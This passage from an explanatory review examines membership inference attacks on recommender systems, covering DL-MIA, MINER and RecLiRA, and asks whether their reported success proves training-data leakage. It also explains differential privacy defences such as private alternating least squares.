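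The DL-MIA attack addresses the first error with an encoder, a neural network that splits each difference vector into two parts. One part is meant to capture what recommenders have in common, and the other what is specific to each. The encoder trains on vectors from both the shadow model and the target, and needs no membership labels for the target's users.

To address the second error, DL-MIA gives each vector a weight called a truth-level score. In principle, the score is the classifier's error on the true difference vector divided by its error on the estimated one. The attacker has neither the true vectors nor the target's labels, so the method uses its current estimates instead. It then alternates between updating the scores and retraining the encoder and classifier.

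In one badly mismatched setting, the attacker imitated an item-to-item music recommender with a latent factor model trained on films. DL-MIA raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.980. Across all tests on non-sequential recommenders, DL-MIA's AUC exceeded 0.8 in more than 80% of settings, while the original attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in more than 60%.

Almost all of the improvement came from the alternating step. In one test the full method scored 0.999, compared with 0.553 without that step and 0.525 for the original attack. The step may help by letting the attack adapt to the target's own users, who again fell into two groups, members who received personal lists and non-members who received bestsellers.

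Chi and colleagues later tested DL-MIA with shadow models that used a different algorithm and different data from the target, and its accuracy varied widely. On MovieLens-1M, it correctly classified 98.4% of users of one sequential recommender. Against a neural collaborative filtering model on the same data, it labelled every user a member, including all the non-members.

One membership inference attack needs no shadow model. It compares three lists of items: the target user's history, the user's recommendations, and the recommendations that the service gives to an empty account, which stand in for its popular items. The attacker still needs some set of ratings from which to derive item vectors, and averages the vectors for each list. α₁ is the distance between the averages for the recommendations and the popular items, and α₂ is the distance between the averages for the recommendations and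 the history. If α₁ is larger than α₂, the recommendations are closer to the user's history than to the popular items, and the attacker concludes that the user is a member.

If Dev gets the lantern and the rucksack, the recommendations average (1.7, 0.3), the popular items (0.5, 2) and the history (1.75, 0.25). The recommendations are then about 2.08 from the popular items (α₁) and 0.07 from the history (α₂), so the attack flags Dev as a member. For a member who mostly buys bestsellers, both distances would be small, and the attack could classify them either way.

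The table gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate, for five recommenders. The last three are sequential.

| Recommender | MovieLens-1M (films) | Amazon Beauty | Ta-feng (groceries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item | 61.1% / 2.5% | 63.0% / 0% | 96.1% / 0% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 96.0% / 2.5% | 24.1% / 0% | 71.3% / 0% |
| BERT4Rec | 67.5% / 5.9% | 38.6% / 0% | 21.0% / 0% |
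| Caser | 99.7% / 2.5% | 45.3% / 0% | 95.4% / 0% |
| GRU4Rec | 99.9% / 3.3% | 84.5% / 0% | 98.3% / 0% |

(For BERT4Rec on the grocery data, the paper also prints an accuracy of 64.5%, which would fit a true positive rate of 29% rather than 21%. One of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

By these figures, the attack misses many members in some settings but is rarely wrong when it flags someone. The test design helps explain why it is rarely wrong. Non-members and the empty account both received popular items, so α₁ is close to zero for non-members and the rule can almost never flag them. The assumption that newcomers receive popular items would fail on a service that personalises their lists, for example by using their friends' tastes. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

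The attack is also fast, taking 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for the original attack and about 2.7 hours for DL-MIA. Unlike the original, it doesn't depend on long recommendation lists. In a test against GRU4Rec on MovieLens-1M, accuracy stayed above 97.5% at every list length from 10 to 100 and was slightly higher with short lists.

### Copying a sequential recommender

A sequential recommender can make all of these attacks harder. It uses a person's recent history when it serves a request, so it can produce a well-matched list for someone whose data it never trained on. A close match between the history and the list is then weak evidence of membership.

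Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack called ME-MIA in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*. It starts by copying the target recommender. According to a survey by He and colleagues, the attacker queries the target with sequences of interactions and trains a copy to recommend the same items in the same order. The target shows only lists of recommendations, but the attacker can see everything inside the copy, including its scores for individual items. If the copy is faithful, these scores may preserve small differences between members and non-members that the lists don't show.

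The copy doesn't reveal who the target's members are, so the attacker also trains a shadow model with known members, using the same objective, to learn which combinations of scores, ranks and similarities indicate membership. Errors in the copy carry over into the final membership decision.

Two variants reduce the data the attacker needs. One creates extra sequences by replacing some items in real ones with items that have similar embeddings in the copy. The other generates whole sequences item by item and needs no real histories for the copying stage, but this makes the attack less effective, according to the survey. It is also unclear, according to the survey, whether the method works on non-sequential recommenders.

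Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, argue that existing methods for the copying stage make unrealistic assumptions about the data available to an attacker. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that an attacker needs a sample of its customers' histories to copy its recommender.

### Single purchases and friendships

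Averaging a whole history blurs the effect of any one purchase, so interaction-level attacks need a different measure. According to the survey, Zhong and colleagues developed the first interaction-level attack on recommenders trained in one place. (Other attacks target federated learning, where the attacker can watch the updates that devices send.) Their attack, MINER, targets recommenders that use a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which director made which film.

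MINER measures the distance between the candidate item's vector and the vector of each item in the user's recommendation list. It divides each distance by log₂(rank + 1), where rank is the recommended item's position in the list. The divisor is 1 for the first item and 3 for the seventh, so the same distance counts three times as much in first place as in seventh. MINER does this with four definitions of distance and passes the results to a classifier.

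Most interactions in a typical dataset involve a few popular items, so a classifier trained on such data would learn little about rare items, which are often more sensitive. MINER's classifier therefore has two branches, one trained on the original data and the other on a rebalanced version that gives rare items more weight.

According to He and colleagues in *RecPS*, the MINER paper reported a true positive rate of about 15% at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 products, of which the target bought 20, and the shop trained its recommender on all 20 purchases. At those rates, the attack flags three real purchases and 49 products that the target never bought. The attack does better than guessing, but a flag is weak evidence that the target bought that product.

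An attack by Zhao and colleagues infers social ties from recommendations, relying on the fact that friends tend to have similar tastes. As the survey explains, the attacker collects the top-K lists of many users and builds a graph that connects each user to the recommended items. A second graph, from another source, shows friendships among a different set of people. The attacker trains one neural network on each graph, combines the results for each pair of users, and trains a classifier to predict whether the two are connected.

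Suppose the attack correctly reports that Ana and Chloe are friends. They may have wanted to keep this private, and it has now leaked or at least become easy to guess. But the attack hasn't shown that the recommender trained on their friendship. According to the survey, detecting a friendship is the same as detecting training data only if the friendships used to score the attack are exactly those in the training data.

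### RecLiRA: one interaction against hundreds of models

RecLiRA, the attack in *RecPS*, tries to answer the more precise question of whether the model is more confident about a given interaction than it would have been without that interaction in its training data. It needs more access than the attacks above, because it uses the model's predicted probability for the user and item in question, so an outsider who sees only recommendation lists could not run it. It is intended for operators who test their own systems by simulating a strong attacker.

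The method comes from LiRA, an attack that Carlini and colleagues designed for classifiers in 2022. RecLiRA first trains about 500 shadow models, each on a random half of the interactions. Any given purchase is therefore in the training data of about 250 models and missing from the other 250. The next step turns each predicted probability p into a measure of confidence:

q = |2p − 1|, and then φ = ln(q / (1 − q))

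The logarithm spreads out values of q close to 1, where confident predictions crowd together, and the resulting values of φ roughly follow a bell curve. (A confident prediction that Dev will not buy something gives the same q as an equally confident prediction that Dev will. This could mislead the attack about a purchase that was out of character and not in the training data.)

LiRA's full version fits two bell curves to φ values for the record being tested, one from models trained with the record and one from models trained without it. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the target model's φ divided by the height of the second at the same point.

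Suppose Dev's shop now uses a model that outputs probabilities, and it gives a 95% probability that Dev interacts with the stove. Then q is 0.9 and φ is ln 9, or about 2.2. Models trained without the purchase have an average φ of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. That average corresponds to a probability of about 85%, which is high because Dev owns a tent and tent owners tend to buy stoves. Models trained with the purchase have an average φ of 2.2 and the same standard deviation. The likelihood ratio is about 15, so the target model's confidence is about 15 times as likely if the model trained on the purchase than if it didn't.

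Dev's tastes alone would lead a model to predict the stove at 85%, so an attacker who flagged every prediction above 80% would have flagged it even if the shop had never trained on that purchase. Comparing the shop's model with other models corrects for this, because only the excess over 85% counts as evidence that the purchase was in the training data.

RecLiRA uses a version of this test that needs less computation. It fits only the curve for models trained without the record and calculates the share of that curve below the target's φ. In Dev's case this is about 99%, so about one in a hundred models trained without the purchase would produce a φ at least as high.

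The published algorithm saves more work by fitting one curve to about 30 left-out interactions and using it for every user and item. That weakens the correction for taste. The model's prediction for a keen camper and a stove may be high compared with predictions for people and products in general, even if the purchase was never in the training data. (The privacy scores that *RecPS* derives from the attack compensate to some extent, by using a separate threshold for each interaction.)

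He et al. compared RecLiRA with MINER on three datasets and two recommenders, neural collaborative filtering and LightGCN, which learns from a graph of users and items. RecLiRA's AUC was above 0.9 in every case and about 0.99 on the Amazon music and beauty data. It also had a higher true positive rate at low false positive rates, where MINER did poorly.

This is the strongest published evidence that attackers can infer single interactions, but it has limits. RecLiRA's shadow models had the same architecture and training procedure as the target. MINER had to be modified because neither recommender uses a knowledge graph. However, He and colleagues report that the modified version did at least as well at low false positive rates as the original had.

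The paper also plots the low end of the curves without stating exact rates, and it treats false positive rates below 10% as low. For the attacker with 1,000 candidate products and 20 real purchases, a 10% false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging 98 products as purchases, even if the attack found all 20 real ones. At 0.1%, one of the levels the survey recommends reporting, the attacker would wrongly flag about one.

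The computation needed to train 500 shadow models also limits who can use the method. It is manageable for a benchmark of a million ratings, but probably not for a commercial model that learns from billions of interactions. RecLiRA does not work on every recommender either. He and colleagues exclude matrix factorisation, for example, because its scores rank items but are not probabilities.

### What each attack needs and can establish

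All of the user-level attacks below assume that the attacker already knows much of the target's history, so they reveal little new about the target's tastes. They are useful to the attacker because they link the target to a particular service or dataset. The interaction-level attacks can confirm a purchase, but only one the attacker already suspects.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What else the attacker needs | What a correct "yes" establishes |
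|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' original attack | The user's recommendation list, preferably a long one | The user's history; ratings for the whole catalogue; a shadow model close to the target | The recommender trained on the user's history |
| DL-MIA | Lists for many users | Their histories; ratings for the whole catalogue; a shadow model, which may differ from the target | The same |
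| Shadow-free attack | The user's list and an empty account's list | The user's history; ratings for the whole catalogue; a service that shows newcomers popular items | The same |
| ME-MIA | Lists returned for many submitted sequences | The user's history; a copy of the target; a shadow model | The same, for a sequential recommender |
| MINER | The user's ranked list | A suspected interaction; item vectors that draw on a knowledge graph; labelled examples for the classifier | The recommender trained on that interaction |
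| Social-tie attack | Lists for many users | A social graph from another source | The two people are connected; training use only if the training data held the same ties |
| RecLiRA | The predicted probability for one user and item | A suspected interaction; similar data; the target's architecture; about 500 shadow models | The recommender trained on that interaction |

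## Whether a successful membership attack proves that training data leaked

Zhang and colleagues' original attack reached an AUC of 0.998 on MovieLens-1M, which sounds like proof that a film service exposes its customers. Getting from such a result to a real danger takes four premises:

1. The members and non-members in the experiment resemble those of a live service.
2. The attack's signal comes from training on the target's data.
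3. The attacker can see the target's recommendations and history, and learns something new from the attack.
4. The measured error rates hold for the people the attacker is interested in.

### Personalised lists and bestsellers

The first premise is doubtful for much of the published work, because members received personalised lists and non-members received the most popular items. Zhang and colleagues attribute their attack's success partly to this difference.

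Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* that an existing customer can be a non-member, for instance after opting out of data collection. Suppose Dev opts out of training but still wants recommendations. The shop builds its similarity table from other people's purchases, looks up Dev's tent in it and recommends a stove. Dev's list matches his history because it was personalised, so the attack wrongly outputs "member" even though his data wasn't used for training.

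Some services do fit the experiment. A basic matrix factorisation model has no embedding for a customer until a training run includes them, so the service may well show newcomers bestsellers until then. On such a service, a personalised list is good evidence of membership. But anyone could notice that the list differs from the bestsellers, and that difference doesn't show that the model reveals any particular purchase.

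### What Popularity Randomization shows

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence called Popularity Randomization, which shows each non-member a random tenth of a larger pool of popular items instead of showing them all the same bestsellers. For lists of 100, the system picks at random from the 1,000 most popular items.

The defence reduced the attack's AUC by more than 12% for item-to-item recommenders, 33% for latent factor models and 41% for neural collaborative filtering. On Amazon Digital Music, the AUC against the neural recommender fell from 0.987 to 0.576. Against the latent factor model, it fell to between 0.500 and 0.513 on all three datasets, about chance. The item-to-item recommender remained vulnerable, with an AUC of 0.812 on the music data. Recommendation quality fell by only 2% for an item-to-item recommender on MovieLens-1M, but the loss falls on newcomers, and 1,000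 films is more than a quarter of that dataset's catalogue.

The defence does not change the trained model or the members' lists, so any trace of training in those lists remains. Yet the attack on the latent factor model stopped working, which suggests that the attack had mostly been detecting bestseller lists.

Popularity Randomization therefore depends on the same assumption as the attack, that the service gives newcomers bestseller lists. If the service personalises their lists instead, the defence has nothing to randomise. In their survey, He and colleagues make this objection and doubt that the defence is practical. They add that personalised lists can also leak information, citing Zhu and colleagues' attack on sequential recommenders.

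### Two people with identical histories

To test the second premise, suppose the shop now uses a sequential recommender, which reads a customer's history at each visit and has no separate embedding for each user. The shop trained it on Dev's forty purchases. Esra joined after training finished and has since bought the same forty products in the same order.

The model receives the same input for Dev and Esra, so it gives them the same list. An attack that compares lists with histories therefore computes the same score for both. It flags either both or neither, and it is wrong about one of them whatever threshold the attacker chooses.

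Long histories are almost never identical, so a successful attack may single out one person. If nobody else has bought anything like Dev's forty products, evidence that the model trained on such a history points to Dev. Near matches are a more common problem than exact ones. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They concluded that the attacks can identify a group of records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which of those records it trained on.

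*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a data point in the training set. For Dev, this is the difference between the model's output after training with his history and what it would have output after training without it. The similarity between Dev's history and his list doesn't measure that effect, because Esra's list is just as similar to her history.

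Directly measuring the effect of including a record means training the model many times, so evaluators take shortcuts. Some train once, with a random selection of test records included, but the included records can affect one another's results. Others take an existing model and collect members and non-members afterwards, but the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

This second problem is widespread in other fields. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested benchmarks for attacks on text and image models by training simple classifiers on features of the data alone. These classifiers make no use of the model under attack, so they should do no better than chance, but they could tell members from non-members on most of the recent benchmarks tested. A recommender experiment could have the same flaw. If the members are last year's customers and the non-members are this year's, a classifier can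 separate them by which products were popular each year.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a control called a blind baseline. The evaluator repeats the test on a model trained on entirely different data, keeping the same membership labels, and counts only the extra accuracy on the real target. Suppose an attack is 80% accurate against the recommender in Dev's shop and 75% accurate against one trained on other customers. Only the five-point difference is evidence of a leak from training. When matching non-members are unavailable, *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) proposes estimating what their scores would have been from how scores vary among the non-members the auditor does have.

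### Attacks when everyone gets a personalised list

In a 2025 paper, Chi and colleagues tested hybrid recommenders that use one algorithm for everybody. These combine interactions with attributes such as age and occupation, so they can personalise a newcomer's list. Against two of them, the original attack and DL-MIA were only 49% to 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

This fits the suspicion that the older attacks detected a switch between algorithms, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers trained the shadow models on a different dataset and with a different algorithm from the target's, and the original attack had already performed badly under those conditions when non-members received bestsellers. Some signal also remained, since the original attack still identified up to 25% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

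The paper's own attack did much better. It requests one list using the target's history and attributes, and a reference list using the attributes alone. It then computes

ρ = (distance from the target's list to the history) ÷ (distance from the target's list to the reference list)

and flags the target as a member if ρ is below 1. At a 1% false positive rate it caught between 56% and 99.8% of members, depending on the recommender and dataset.

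Esra is again the difficult case, because if the service uses her history, her list should move away from the reference list and towards her purchases, which lowers ρ even though she is a non-member. The paper doesn't specify how the recommender used non-members' histories. In one setting every non-member had a ρ above 1, as expected if their histories had little effect on their lists. The attack may therefore have detected whether the recommender used a history at serving time. To rule this out, the experiment would need non-members whose histories the recommender uses in the same way as members'.

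### What the attacker already knows

The third premise is hard for an outsider to satisfy. Dev's personal list appears only in his account, and someone who can open the account can probably read his order history too. With a sequential recommender, an attacker might get the same list by copying Dev's known purchases into a new account. But the new account is in Esra's position, and its list can show only that the model trained on a history like Dev's.

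An attacker who already has the history and the list may learn little more from a correct "member" result. There are three replies to this objection, some stronger than others.

The best argument for treating a successful membership attack as a leak is that membership can itself be the secret. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) included hospital discharge records among its tests for this reason. Someone who knows what Dev buys from a pharmacy may not know that he attends a particular clinic, and an attack on a model trained on that clinic's records could reveal it.

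A second reply is that the attacker may need only part of the history, which is plausible because many attacks average a user's items, and a decent sample can have a similar average to the whole. According to He and colleagues' survey, Yang and Liu's attack on recommenders that share data between domains also works from partial information. It also uses recommendations in one domain to infer membership in another, so a person's book recommendations might reveal that a linked health shop's data was used. However, the main user-level experiments gave the attacker the target's recorded history, so they don't show how quickly accuracy falls when much of it is missing.

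The third reply is that users could audit a company, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Dev has his own history and list, so he has the access he needs, but proving that the company trained on his data is harder. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that an accuser must show that the attack would rarely output "member" if the company had not used the data. An outsider can't measure that false positive rate without knowing the training set or retraining the model. Rezaei and Liu describe how a company could exploit this in court by showing that the auditor's attack also flags similar records the company never used.

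Zhang, Das and colleagues propose sounder tests, one of which uses canaries, data planted so that its use can be detected later. A consumer group might list 1,000 unlikely pairs of obscure products, choose one pair at random and have volunteers buy both items. Months later, it checks from other accounts how strongly the shop links each pair. If the shop ignored the purchases, the chosen pair has only a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking first. The group knows this false positive rate because it chose the pair at random. The test may still miss a shop that used the data, because a few purchases may not be enough to change its recommendations.

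### When members are rare

Most experiments use about as many members as non-members, but an attacker searching a town for a clinic's patients would encounter far more non-members. The shadow-free attack by Chi and colleagues had a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 2.5% against neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens-1M. If those rates held for 10,000 candidates, of whom 1% were members, the attack would flag 96 of the 100 members and about 248 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about 28% of the people flagged would be members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the figure would be over 97%.

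The table compares that attack with two hypothetical ones. Accuracy is for equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Members among those flagged, if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-free attack | 96% | 2.5% | 97% | 28% |
| The same, but missing nobody | 100% | 2.5% | 99% | 29% |
| A more cautious attack | 20% | 0.05% | 60% | 80% |

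Reducing false positives helps the attacker far more than finding the last few members. The cautious attack has low average accuracy, yet four in five of the users it labels as members are members. This is why He and colleagues' survey recommends reporting results at false positive rates as low as 0.1%, but measuring such low rates takes a large test. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, so even if all of them were non-members, a rate of 0.1% would mean only about six false positives.

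The same applies to the shadow-free attack's false positive rates of zero on the Amazon and grocery data. If an attack made no errors on 1,000 non-members, for example, its true false positive rate could still be about 0.3%.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applied a similar standard to attacks on machine-learning models in general. It assumed that 10% of candidates were members and called an attack reliable if at least 95% of those it flagged were members. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset met this standard. One attack had perfect precision on a dataset of handwritten digits but found only one member.

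Keeping false positives low is not the right priority for every purpose. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a developer removing unauthorised records from a training set, for whom missing a record is worse than a false alarm. A 28% hit rate can also be dangerous, because it is 28 times the starting probability and a blackmailer or an insurer may not need certainty. People who are wrongly flagged can suffer too.

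Average rates also may not apply to the people who matter most. If the clinic treats diabetes, other people with diabetes probably have histories similar to those of its patients. An attack could flag few of the town's residents overall but most of those with diabetes, including people who have never visited the clinic.

### Which recommender results survive

The first two objections apply least to RecLiRA, the interaction-level attack in *RecPS*. He and colleagues assigned interactions to the shadow models at random, so the models trained with a purchase differ systematically from those trained without it only in that purchase. This is close to the causal comparison needed in Dev's case. The AUC of over 0.9 is good evidence that training leaves detectable traces of single interactions in a model's predicted probabilities.

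The size of the effect is less certain. RecLiRA draws all its shadow datasets from one fixed pool, and *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inflates estimates of vulnerability. Ordinary taste may also account for some of the signal. And RecLiRA fails the third premise for outsiders, who can't see the probabilities it uses.

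MINER, which uses lists, does poorly on the fourth premise, because at its reported error rates false alarms would far outnumber real purchases.

The sceptical reading is therefore right about most of the striking user-level results. These results show that an attacker can often tell a personalised list from a list of bestsellers. They are weak evidence that an outsider can tell whether a user's data was used in training when a live service personalises everyone's list.

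Concern about membership attacks is justified for insiders, who can see the probabilities that RecLiRA needs, and for services where membership reveals an illness. Some concern about outsiders is also justified, because they may find some of the same traces in the scores of a copied recommender. A failed attack shows only that one method failed, and a better one may succeed against the same model.

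## Differential privacy for recommenders

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data, or a single record, can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. This limit holds against every attack, including future ones. The operator achieves it by adding random noise, usually during training, which makes recommendations less accurate.

### The definition

A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

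Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs.

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one record added, removed or changed. A(D) is the trained model, which differs from run to run because of the noise. S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that put the diabetes book on the bat detector's related-items list. Pr is the probability that a training run produces an outcome in S. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee through the factor e^ε, where e is about 2.718, and a smaller epsilon gives a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes whose probabilities differ by more than that factor.

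Suppose the book appears on the list in 10% of training runs without Dev's purchase. If δ is close to zero, adding the purchase can raise that to at most 11% when ε is 0.1, or 27% when ε is 1. The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the purchase can't make the book appear much less often either.

Delta has to be very small. An algorithm that picked one of n customers at random and published that customer's full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Researchers usually assume a δ far below 1/n, according to Berlowitz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *EANA*, but several of the results below use 1/n itself. (The algorithms behind those results add noise to everything they release, so they don't fail in this drastic way.)

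Differential privacy is useful partly because of the post-processing rule, described in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024). Under this rule, anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is equally private. If a shop's item embeddings are private, so are the related-items lists it derives from them alone.

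Under the composition rule, the epsilons of successive releases add up. A shop that retrains on the same purchases every week with ε = 1 reaches a total ε of 52 after a year. More careful accounting can give a smaller total, but the total still grows with each release. An epsilon for a service that keeps retraining therefore means little without the period it covers.

### A limit on every membership attack

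Suppose Dev's record is in D but not in D′. A membership attack examines the trained model and outputs "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of models for which it outputs "member". Then Pr[A(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate (FPR), and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

A mirrored limit comes from the models for which the attack outputs "non-member". Applying the definition to them with D and D′ swapped gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

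TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

Both limits apply to every attack, so the lower one sets the highest possible true positive rate. The table shows this maximum when δ is negligible.

| Epsilon | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 5 and the same false-positive rate, the limit rises to 99.3%.

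When δ is negligible, a "member" result can multiply the odds that someone is a patient of the clinic by at most e^ε. Because the clinic treats 1% of the town, a flagged resident has at most a 2.7% chance of being a patient if ε is 1, 17% if ε is 3, and 60% if ε is 5.

Published epsilons of 10 or 20 guarantee almost no protection against membership inference. An attack on such a model may still fail, because the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record and sees the whole model, and someone who sees only top-K lists has much less to work with. Parsarad and Wagner cite a 2024 evaluation by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which noisy training protected data better than several newer defences, even at high epsilons. This supports using noise when a small epsilon would reduce accuracy too much, but the evidence comes from tested attacks, not from the guarantee.

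### One interaction or a whole customer

A "record" in the definition of differential privacy can be a single interaction, such as buying a stove, or one customer's whole history. Interaction-level privacy hides whether the customer bought the stove, while user-level privacy hides whether their history was in the data at all.

Chua and colleagues give a way to turn an interaction-level privacy guarantee into a customer-level one. The operator keeps at most k interactions per customer and trains with interaction-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Each customer then has a guarantee with ε multiplied by k and δ multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

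If a customer, Dev, has fifty interactions in the data, ε = 1 per interaction gives Dev only ε = 50, with δ far above 1, so the guarantee is meaningless. Reaching ε = 1 for Dev this way requires training with ε = 0.02 per interaction, which adds far more noise. A lower cap on k, the number of interactions per customer, reduces the noise needed but discards data from the most active customers.

User-level privacy is harder to achieve, but recommenders usually need it more. Most membership attacks in the literature test for a person's whole history, and at a clinic the secret is that someone is a patient rather than which leaflet they read. One person's interactions are also correlated, and Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Private Alternating Least Squares* that an attacker can use these correlations as a fingerprint. Hiding any one of Dev's camping purchases does little to hide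 that he camps, because the other thirty-nine still reveal it.

Interaction-level privacy can still protect a single unusual purchase, like the diabetes book, provided that Dev's other purchases don't hint at it.

### Noise before collection

In the usual arrangement, the shop holds the true data and adds noise later. With local differential privacy, each customer's device adds noise before sending anything, so the shop never sees the true record. Formally, for any two records a customer might have, the probabilities of sending any given report must differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small δ if the method needs one.

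The simplest method is randomised response. For each product, the device reports whether the customer bought it. The report is correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and false otherwise. With ε = 1, it is correct about 73% of the time.

That works for a survey with one question, but not for a catalogue. Suppose the shop sells 10,000 products and Dev has bought 40. With ε = 1 per product, the report would contain about 29 of his real purchases and about 2,680 false ones. Even with ε = 5 it would contain about 40 real purchases and 67 false ones. The shop can correct for the noise in totals over many customers, but it learns very little about Dev himself. And this epsilon covers one product, so the guarantee for his whole history is much weaker. (The main use for local noise is in systems that leave raw data on people's devices.)

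### Joint differential privacy

Standard user-level differential privacy rules out personal recommendations. If the output includes a user's own list, the definition requires that list to look much the same whether or not the system has any data about that user.

Joint differential privacy solves this by excluding the customer's own list from the outputs that the privacy definition covers. Whatever Dev's history contains, the lists and other outputs of all other customers together must satisfy the (ε, δ) limit, but his own list can use his history freely. Kearns and colleagues formalised the idea in 2014. Chien and colleagues describe a relaxation of this kind as necessary for learning useful recommendations under user-level privacy.

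The guarantee covers several attacks from earlier sections. An observer of public lists learns little if those lists also come from private outputs. Someone who opens many fake accounts and combines their recommendations also learns little, because the definition treats all other customers' outputs as a single output. An attacker who copies Dev's purchases into a new account gets a list that depends on the attacker's own input and the private model, so the guarantee covers that list too.

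Joint differential privacy does not protect Dev against someone who can see Dev's own recommendations, such as a flatmate who shares a tablet or an employee with access to live requests. Many published membership attacks assume this access, so a shop cannot cite the joint guarantee as protection against them.

How much such a viewer learns about membership depends on how the shop treats people outside the training data. Suppose the shop computes every list in the same way, from private item embeddings and the customer's own history, whether or not it trained on that history. Dev's list can then reveal his membership only through the item embeddings, so the limit on membership attacks still applies by the post-processing rule. The viewer may learn a lot about what Dev buys, but little about whether the shop trained on his history.

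If the shop gives non-members bestsellers instead, a personalised list gives membership away however much noise the item embeddings contain.

### Private alternating least squares

Alternating least squares (ALS) is another way to train the matrix factorisation model from the four-customer shop. It fixes the item embeddings and solves for the best embedding for each user, then fixes those and solves for each item. An item's new embedding v depends on the people who rated it through just two sums:

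H = λI + Σ u uᵀ and w = Σ r u, which give v = H⁻¹ w

Here u is the embedding of a user who rated the item, r is that user's rating, I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty on large numbers. Data passes from one user to another only through H and w, so these are the only places in the training loop that need noise. The private version by Chien and colleagues, DPALS, works as follows:

1. Start with random item embeddings, and cut any rating above a fixed maximum down to that maximum.
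2. Compute each user's embedding from the item embeddings and the user's own ratings, without noise. If the embedding is longer than a set limit, shrink it to the limit.
3. Use at most k ratings from each user in the sums for items.
4. Compute H and w for every item and add random Gaussian noise to both.
5. Repair H by setting any negative eigenvalues to zero, then solve for the item's embedding.
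6. Return to step 2 and repeat.

Steps 1 to 3 limit how much any one person can change the sums, and the noise in step 4 hides a change of that size. Step 2 needs no noise because nobody else sees a user's embedding, which is why the guarantee is joint differential privacy. Accuracy was very poor without step 5, though privacy doesn't require it.

The amount of noise depends on the multiplier

σ = √(2kT × (ε + ln(1/δ))) / ε

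where T is the number of rounds. With 50 ratings per user, two rounds and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 50 for ε = 1 and 6.6 for ε = 10. The noise grows with the square root of k, so protecting fifty ratings together takes about seven times as much noise as protecting one. ALS also suits private training because it needs few rounds. The best private models on MovieLens used between one and three, against 15 for the ordinary version.

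Only Ben and Chloe have rated the novel in the small shop. If ratings go up to 5 and user embeddings have a maximum length of 1, they can add at most 10 to the length of w. With σ = 50, the noise in each number of w has a standard deviation of 250, so the novel's embedding would be meaningless. If 10,000 customers had rated the novel and their contributions added up to 20,000, the same noise would be only about 1% of the total.

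Rare items are therefore the weak point, because the operator can't give them less noise without exposing the few people who rated them. To deal with this, Chien and colleagues trained embeddings only for the more popular films, chosen from noisy counts. When they had to drop some of a user's ratings, they also kept those for the least-rated films. The second measure reduced the prediction error from 0.870 to 0.854 at ε = 10.

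The table shows results on two versions of MovieLens, with about 70,000 and 137,000 users. Error is the root mean square error of predicted ratings, in stars. Recall is the share of a user's held-back films that appear in the top 20 recommendations. For users with more than 20 held-back films, it is the share of the 20 recommendations that are held-back films.

| Epsilon, user level | Error on MovieLens 10M (lower is better) | Recall on MovieLens 20M (higher is better) |
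|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 31.2% |
| 5 | 0.873 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.853 | 33.7% |
| 20 | 0.837 | 34.4% |
| No privacy | 0.785 | 36.0% |

(The last recall figure is the best that Chien and colleagues found in earlier work for ordinary ALS. A more complex model without privacy had reached 41.4%.)

At ε = 1, where the limit on membership attacks is meaningful, recall was about 13% lower than without privacy. A service with sensitive data might accept that loss. Predictions of exact ratings suffered more, with an error about 20% higher. On a smaller test with the 400 most popular films, DPALS had an error 7% to 11.6% lower than the best earlier private method.

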